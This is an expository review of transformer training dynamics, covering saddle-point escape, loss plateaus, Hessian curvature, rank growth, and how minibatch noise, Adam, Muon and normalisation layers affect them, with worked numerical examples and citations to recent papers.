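In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari looked for several signs of saddle escape together in a small transformer learning to break synthetic text at a fixed width. The study built on *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues showed that Anthropic's large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along curves in its hidden space, and uses them to decide where to break the line. Chaudhari studied how such a curve forms during training.

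The model began to place line breaks accurately as its representation of the character count formed an ordered, one-dimensional curve. Removing the part of the hidden space that contains the count had no effect early in training, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the curve formed. During the transition, the changes in the attention weights were low-rank, and a direction of negative curvature in the loss appeared and then disappeared. The transition came later when the starting weights were smaller.

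Reducing the starting scale is an intervention, and each reduction slowed training, as predicted. This slowdown fits both an ordinary saddle and a degenerate one. Measuring how the delay grows as the scale shrinks would help distinguish them, because the delay is logarithmic in the starting scale at an ordinary saddle and grows much more steeply at a degenerate one.

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, measured the curvature of the loss for a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 parameters. Each input contained a string with K possible answers and a selector that determined which one was correct. The model first learned to give the K answers equal probability, and the loss stayed close to ln K for thousands of steps before dropping almost to zero. With K = 20, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue on the plateau was about 2.8 and its smallest was about −0.005. Sahasrabudhe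 reports that the smallest eigenvalue became positive after the drop.

That last value cannot be exact, because the symmetry of the logits always gives the Hessian some zero eigenvalues. At most, the measurement shows that the negative curvature became too weak to detect.

Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate of 0.001, a displacement along the direction of the negative eigenvalue would need 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, but the plateau lasted only a few thousand. The model was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, and its rescaling of the gradients could make the growth much faster. If so, the Hessian eigenvalue alone does not predict how long the plateau lasts.

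The weights moved in a more consistent direction when the loss dropped. On the plateau, successive weight changes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.04, close to that of a random walk. It rose to about 0.8 at the transition. The selector began to influence the output about halfway through the plateau, so the model was making progress before the loss dropped.

The length of the plateau depended on the number of training examples, not on K. With 10,000 examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps for every K tested between 5 and 36. Its length grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 1.19, which Sahasrabudhe leaves unexplained. Most of the measurements come from a single random seed. For those with three seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22% and 71% of its mean.

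### Curvature in ordinary pretraining

Negative curvature is common in ordinary language-model training. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. They measured the curvature after Adam's rescaling, which is more relevant to how the weights move than the plain Hessian. The smallest eigenvalue was persistently negative, and after the learning rate's initial rise, its magnitude was at most about a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue.

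A negative eigenvalue therefore indicates a saddle escape only if it appears near a critical point and the weights move along the corresponding direction. It is more informative if it then disappears, as in Chaudhari's experiment.

The usual shortcut for estimating the smallest eigenvalue is to compute the Hessian on one batch of data. Cai and colleagues point out that the resulting value is, on average, no higher than the full Hessian's smallest eigenvalue and can be substantially lower. To avoid this bias, they used an estimate based on many batches.

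When training continued from a checkpoint on a quadratic approximation of the loss, the weights diverged at every learning rate because the approximation falls without limit along directions of negative curvature. Training on the true loss remained stable. Linearisation may still describe the start of an escape in a large model, but it cannot describe a long stretch of training from a single checkpoint.

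### Rank in ordinary pretraining

If training opens new directions one after another, some measure of rank should start low and rise. The clearest example in a large model is the unembedding matrix of OLMo-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that 512 directions captured nearly all the variation between the matrix's rows at steps 150 and 1,000. At the end of training, 512 directions captured only 26% to 41% of the variation in the models studied. Rank therefore increased greatly, but these measurements do not show whether directions appeared one at a time or many together.

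Attention weights often behave differently. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), their stable rank dropped sharply early in language pretraining and then levelled off. The drop resembles condensation, but the later rise is missing. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), the stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training, while the matrices that write into the residual connections kept gaining rank for as long as the learning rate stayed constant. In the one-layer theory, by contrast, the query and key weights start to grow only after the other matrices have nearly settled.

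Rank can both rise and fall over a long training run. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the singular values of one feed-forward layer in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters grew unequally and later contracted. Different growth rates would produce the unequal growth, but the contraction needs another explanation. *Diffract* (2026) found that after about 100 billion tokens, the norms of the weight matrices peaked and many layers with much lower effective rank appeared.

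A constant rank also does not rule out growth outside the old subspace, because a matrix can turn towards new directions without any change in its singular values. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models, *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) found that the relative sizes of the singular values settled long before the weights themselves. Measuring the changes between checkpoints partly avoids this problem. In models of 60 million to 350 million parameters, *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found that the changes in ordinary training included many small singular values, which several methods that restrict training to low-rank matrices failed to reproduce. A description in terms of a few growing directions would omit these smaller components.

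The earliest steps of pretraining look more like the theory. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Gopalani and Hu found that the average similarity between hidden vectors rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2-7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) shows that OLMo-2-7B still produced repetitive text at step 1,000. A unigram predictor would also have nearly parallel hidden vectors. But the models reached this state almost immediately, without the long initial wait that very small starting weights would cause.

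### Smooth loss curves

The total loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly after the first steps. This may be because it averages over many separate transitions. If each skill or type of context has its own plateau and drop, and the drops come at different times, the total can look smooth.

The two-layer linear networks of Saxe and colleagues show how this could happen. Suppose the data contain directions of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and every direction starts with weights of size 0.001. The first four are half learned at times 6.9, 13.1, 19.1 and 24.9. Weaker directions also take longer to learn once they start. The first goes from 10% to 90% in 2.2 units of time and the fourth in 8.8, so the drops overlap from the third direction onwards. The tenth takes 22 units, but the eleventh is half learned only about five units after it. About four directions are then changing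 at once, and the steps blur together in the total loss.

Training can go through stages that are hard to see in the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) studied attention-only language models with about three million parameters. The models improved first on pairs of tokens, then on longer common sequences, and later on sequences that had already occurred in the context. A summary of the work, *stagewise development in neural networks*, describes this development as hidden. The researchers found the stages by tracking the breadth of the low-loss region around the weights and changes in the model's outputs. This is evidence for hidden stages, but it does not show that each stage ended with an escape from a saddle point.

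The averaging explanation is difficult to refute with the total loss alone, because the curve would also be smooth if the model learned every skill gradually. Testing it requires separate loss curves for different parts of the data, like those Chen and colleagues drew for sequences with different last tokens. Such curves do not always show separate transitions. In two of his experiments, Sahasrabudhe followed 200 groups of examples. The model had solved none of them halfway through the wait, and then learned nearly all of them within the same period. Examples that depend on the same attention head can improve together, so having many such examples does not necessarily smooth the curve.

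## What minibatch noise, Adam and normalisation layers change

The theory assumes gradient flow, but researchers trained most of these transformers with finite steps, gradients estimated from small batches of data (minibatches), and Adam or a similar optimiser. Small finite steps alone change little. Along a direction with curvature −μ, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement by 1 + ημ, so the displacement still grows exponentially. Noise and adaptive step sizes can make a large difference.

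### Guarantees for strict saddles

A strict saddle is a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle if the learning rate is small enough. For the loss x² − y², gradient descent reaches the saddle at the origin only from starts on the line y = 0, which has zero area. Near any strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent never leaves the neighbourhood lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, so they have zero volume. A small learning rate makes each step invertible, so the starts that eventually land on this surface also have zero volume.

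*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-Isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) extended the result to critical points that are not isolated. This extension is necessary for the unigram saddle, because rotating the hidden space of the one-layer transformer gives a continuous family of such saddles.

The proof requires a direction that expands by a constant factor at each step, and a degenerate critical point may not have one. Under dx/dt = x², for example, every trajectory that starts at a negative x converges to zero. These are half of all starting points, so the theorem would be false if it covered all degenerate points.

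The theorem also doesn't limit how long escape takes. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, showed that gradient descent can take exponentially long on fairly ordinary functions with natural random starts. This can happen when the weights pass through a chain of saddles. Suppose the displacement along each escape direction starts at 0.01, shrinks at rate 2 while the weights wait at the previous saddle, and then grows at rate 1 until it reaches 1. The first wait is 4.6 units of time, the second 13.8, the third 32.2 and the tenth about 4,700.

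If noise kept every component at about 0.01, all ten waits would last about 4.6 units. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin et al., 2017) turns this idea into an algorithm. When progress stalls, the algorithm moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position and then resumes gradient descent. It finds an approximate minimum in polynomial time, meaning a point with a small gradient and no markedly negative eigenvalue. A degenerate saddle can meet both conditions, and a random push helps less there. With dx/dt = x², a push to 0.01 still leaves a wait of 99 units, and after a push to −0.01, x moves back towards zero.

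### When noise holds the weights in place

Unlike these random pushes, minibatch noise varies in size with the weights. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients from every minibatch, so the noise cannot separate them. If their weights differ slightly, the noise changes that difference by an amount roughly proportional to it.

Two versions of a one-variable model show why this matters. Let x be the displacement in an unstable direction with growth rate μ, and let dB stand for independent random kicks with mean zero and variance dt:

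constant noise: dx = μx dt + s dB

proportional noise: dx = μx dt + ζx dB

Constant noise lets the weights escape. With μ = 1 and s = 0.01, a displacement that starts at exactly zero typically reaches 1 after about five units of time.

Noise proportional to x, the distance from the critical point, can keep training on a plateau. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean of x grows. But one step of each kind multiplies x by 0.8, so after 100 steps a typical x has shrunk to about 0.00001 of its starting value, while a few runs with enormous values keep the mean growing. In the continuous model, where the mean grows at rate μ and the noise level is ζ, ln x changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2. For μ = 0.02, ζ = 0.1 slows the escape, and ζ = 0.3 prevents it in most runs.

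Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) used this model in *Stochastic Collapse* to explain why stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradient descent on minibatches, can settle on invariant manifolds even where the loss curves downwards away from them. They considered manifolds on which two neurons are identical or a neuron's weights are all zero. In their approximation, ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so large learning rates and small batches make collapse more likely. They also found vanishing and redundant neurons in trained deep networks.

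Proportional noise can especially easily keep training near a critical point along directions with a zero eigenvalue, because any amount of noise is enough when μ = 0. For example, adding such noise with ζ = 0.1 to dx/dt = x² makes ln x change at an average rate of x − 0.005. A displacement of 0.001 would escape after 1,000 time units without noise, but with noise it typically shrinks.

In the one-layer transformer, however, minibatch noise barely slows the escape from the saddle. With token frequencies of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the query and key weights grow away from the unigram saddle at a rate of 0.023. If the other weights stay at the saddle, an estimate of this rate from a single sequence has a standard deviation of about 0.057. At a learning rate of 0.001, even batches of one sequence reduce the average growth rate by only about 0.000002. Noise would hold the weights at the saddle only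 if the learning rate were on the order of ten, far above normal values.

### How Adam changes the gap between directions

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant k. If the gradient g changes slowly and has little noise, each weight moves at a speed of about g/(|g| + k). With k close to zero this is sign descent, in which every weight moves at the same speed however small its gradient.

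Consider two independent two-weight networks, one with target 1 and the other with target 0.25. They stand for a strong and a weak direction in the data. All four weights start at 0.01. The times at which each product reaches half its target are:

| Rule | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 4.6 | 15.6 |
| Adam, k = 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| Adam, k = 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
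| Sign descent | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Each Adam time is the sign-descent time plus k times the gradient-flow time. The loss has a second plateau between the two drops under gradient flow, but no plateaus under sign descent. The weak direction finishes first under sign descent because its weights have less far to move.

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, derive such laws for linear networks of any depth, assuming full gradients and weights already aligned to the target. In their analysis, sign descent escapes saddles, including degenerate ones, in bounded time at every depth, however small the starting weights are. The three-weight network that takes 99 units of time under gradient flow takes 0.78 under sign descent. Increasing k, a constant meant only to prevent division by zero, restores the slow escape, so the choice of k can determine whether there is a plateau.

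The example assumes that each direction has its own weights. Suppose instead that the strong direction is (1, 1) and the weak one is (1, −1), with gradient components 1 and 0.1. The gradient is then (1.1, 0.9), and sign descent turns it into (1, 1), which has no component in the weak direction. Adam can therefore also widen the gap between directions.

Minibatch noise also limits Adam's rescaling. If a weight's average gradient is 0.01 and the noise has standard deviation 1, Adam divides the gradient by about 1. Halving the average gradient then halves the weight's average speed, as in gradient descent. This affects tests of whether a small frequency difference δ controls the growth of a new embedding direction. With little noise, the waiting time under Adam might hardly depend on δ, even if the theory is correct for gradient flow.

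Adam reduces the disadvantage of rare tokens but does not remove it. A token's input embedding receives a gradient only from batches that contain the token. If one batch in 100 contains it and the gradient then has size g, the average gradient is 0.01g and the root-mean-square gradient is 0.1g. Adam therefore moves the embedding at about a tenth of the speed of one that receives g in every batch, while plain SGD moves it at a hundredth. Adam does not necessarily help rare tokens at every stage, because in the one-layer theory attention first distinguishes tokens by the lengths of their embeddings, which are proportional to token frequency, and Adam makes those lengths more equal.

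Because of this rescaling, the theory's growth rates do not predict the timing of the stages that Chen and colleagues saw with Adam. At their learning rate, 350 steps of plain gradient descent would enlarge the growing weights by only about 2%.

### Evidence on Adam and Muon near saddles

*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) proved that sign descent leaves saddles faster than gradient flow in deep diagonal linear networks. For example, if three weights start at 0, 0.01 and 0.01, their product initially changes at a rate of order 10⁻⁸ under gradient flow and 10⁻⁴ under sign descent.

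They also fine-tuned an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 images. At a small learning rate, SGD reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. The Hessian had fewer and weaker negative eigenvalues after training with Adam, as we would expect if Adam escapes saddles faster. But SGD reached 94% with a larger learning rate, so much of the gap may be because SGD's steps were too small.

Adam does not always escape saddles. In *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026), it made early progress on an image-fitting task and then stalled at a saddle. Each training step used the full dataset, so there was no minibatch noise to help it escape. Some slow phases have causes that Adam does not remove. According to *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), when a softmax has to learn a sharply peaked distribution, the loss falls roughly as the inverse cube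 root of training time. The derivation assumes gradient flow, but experiments with Adam gave about the same exponent.

Muon equalises the singular values of each update, so a weak direction keeps its share of the update even if it is spread over many weights. In *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, Long, Gu and Xie (2026) derive an escape bound for Muon that does not grow with the number of dimensions, and argue that AdamW slows down as the number of dimensions grows.

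*To Use or not to Use Muon* shows that an idealised Muon training linear attention learns a component with variance λ in a time proportional to λ^(−1/3), if the context is long and the starting weights are aligned with the components. When the variances range from 0.4 to 0.1, the weakest component takes only 1.6 times as long to learn as the strongest. Under gradient flow, the corresponding waits in the earlier example differed by a factor of 16.

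Skipping the saddles may make a network generalise worse. In the same study, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it predicted sequences with the unseen step −2 almost as well as those with step 2. After training with Muon, it predicted them poorly. The proposed explanation is that learning one component at a time encourages the network to reuse what it already has. But gradual learning is not always better. When images contained both a handwritten digit and a misleading bright pixel, networks trained with SGD relied on the pixel less than those trained with Muon if it was faint, but more if it was bright.

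### Breaking attention's rotational symmetry

Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together does not change the loss, so gradient flow never moves along the directions that rotate them, but optimisers with momentum can.

In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) argue that rotational symmetry is a particular problem for Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser modelled on frictionless motion. The symmetry gives ECD a conserved angular momentum, as in mechanics. Because ECD's total energy is fixed, energy that goes into rotation is not available for reducing the loss.

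Their remedy is to add random vectors to the queries and values, drawing new ones for each batch. Training never adjusts these biases, and the finished model uses their means. A single fixed vector would not be enough, because rotations around it would still be a symmetry. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. The best validation losses from two random seeds were:

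| Optimiser | Standard attention | With random biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

SOAP is an adaptive optimiser that works along directions computed from the gradients. AdamW, whose results got worse, rescales each weight separately and so already breaks the rotational symmetry. These results fit the argument, but the effect depends heavily on the rest of the architecture. With GELU, the more usual activation function in GPT-2, the loss under ECD fell by only about 0.03.

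This breaks symmetry in the architecture, before training begins. It removes directions along which the loss is constant, so the improvement is not evidence that the biases help training leave saddles.

### Normalisation layers and loss spikes

A normalisation layer rescales a vector to a fixed length, as in x/‖x‖, which changes the saddle at the origin. If the one-layer transformer normalised its embeddings, an embedding of length 0.01 would enter attention with length 1. The output projection would receive a gradient of ordinary size from the start, and the first plateau would largely disappear, even with small starting weights. The query and key weights would still multiply each other, so the point where both are zero would remain critical.

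Normalisation also makes training sensitive to small steps when the vector being normalised is close to zero. A sideways step of 0.01 turns the normalised vector by 0.6 degrees if x = (1, 0), but by 45 degrees if x = (0.01, 0). *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, presented at ICML 2026, attributes loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) to this high curvature near zero.

Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024), in *Clustering Head*, describe the mechanism in a transformer with two-dimensional embeddings, whose parts can all be plotted. The model was trained to add the first five of 12 numbers, modulo 2 or 3, and ignore the rest. The loss fell first when the model grouped equivalent inputs and again when the feed-forward layer learned to classify the groups. Gradients were large during both drops and also during loss spikes, so a burst of large gradients alone is not evidence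 of a saddle escape. Odonnat and colleagues suggest smoothing the normalisation near zero to prevent some of the spikes. They found that other spikes occurred because large feed-forward weights turned a small change in the hidden vectors into a large change in the output.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, can make the problem worse by bringing vectors closer to zero before normalisation. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), a transformer with 187 million parameters had fewer spikes and a lower training loss when its feed-forward layers had no weight decay. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* attributes some spikes to Adam's running average of squared gradients, which can stop tracking the current gradient. In *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025), spikes coincided with sudden drops in the number of active neurons,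 and neither occurred when SGD with momentum replaced the adaptive optimiser.
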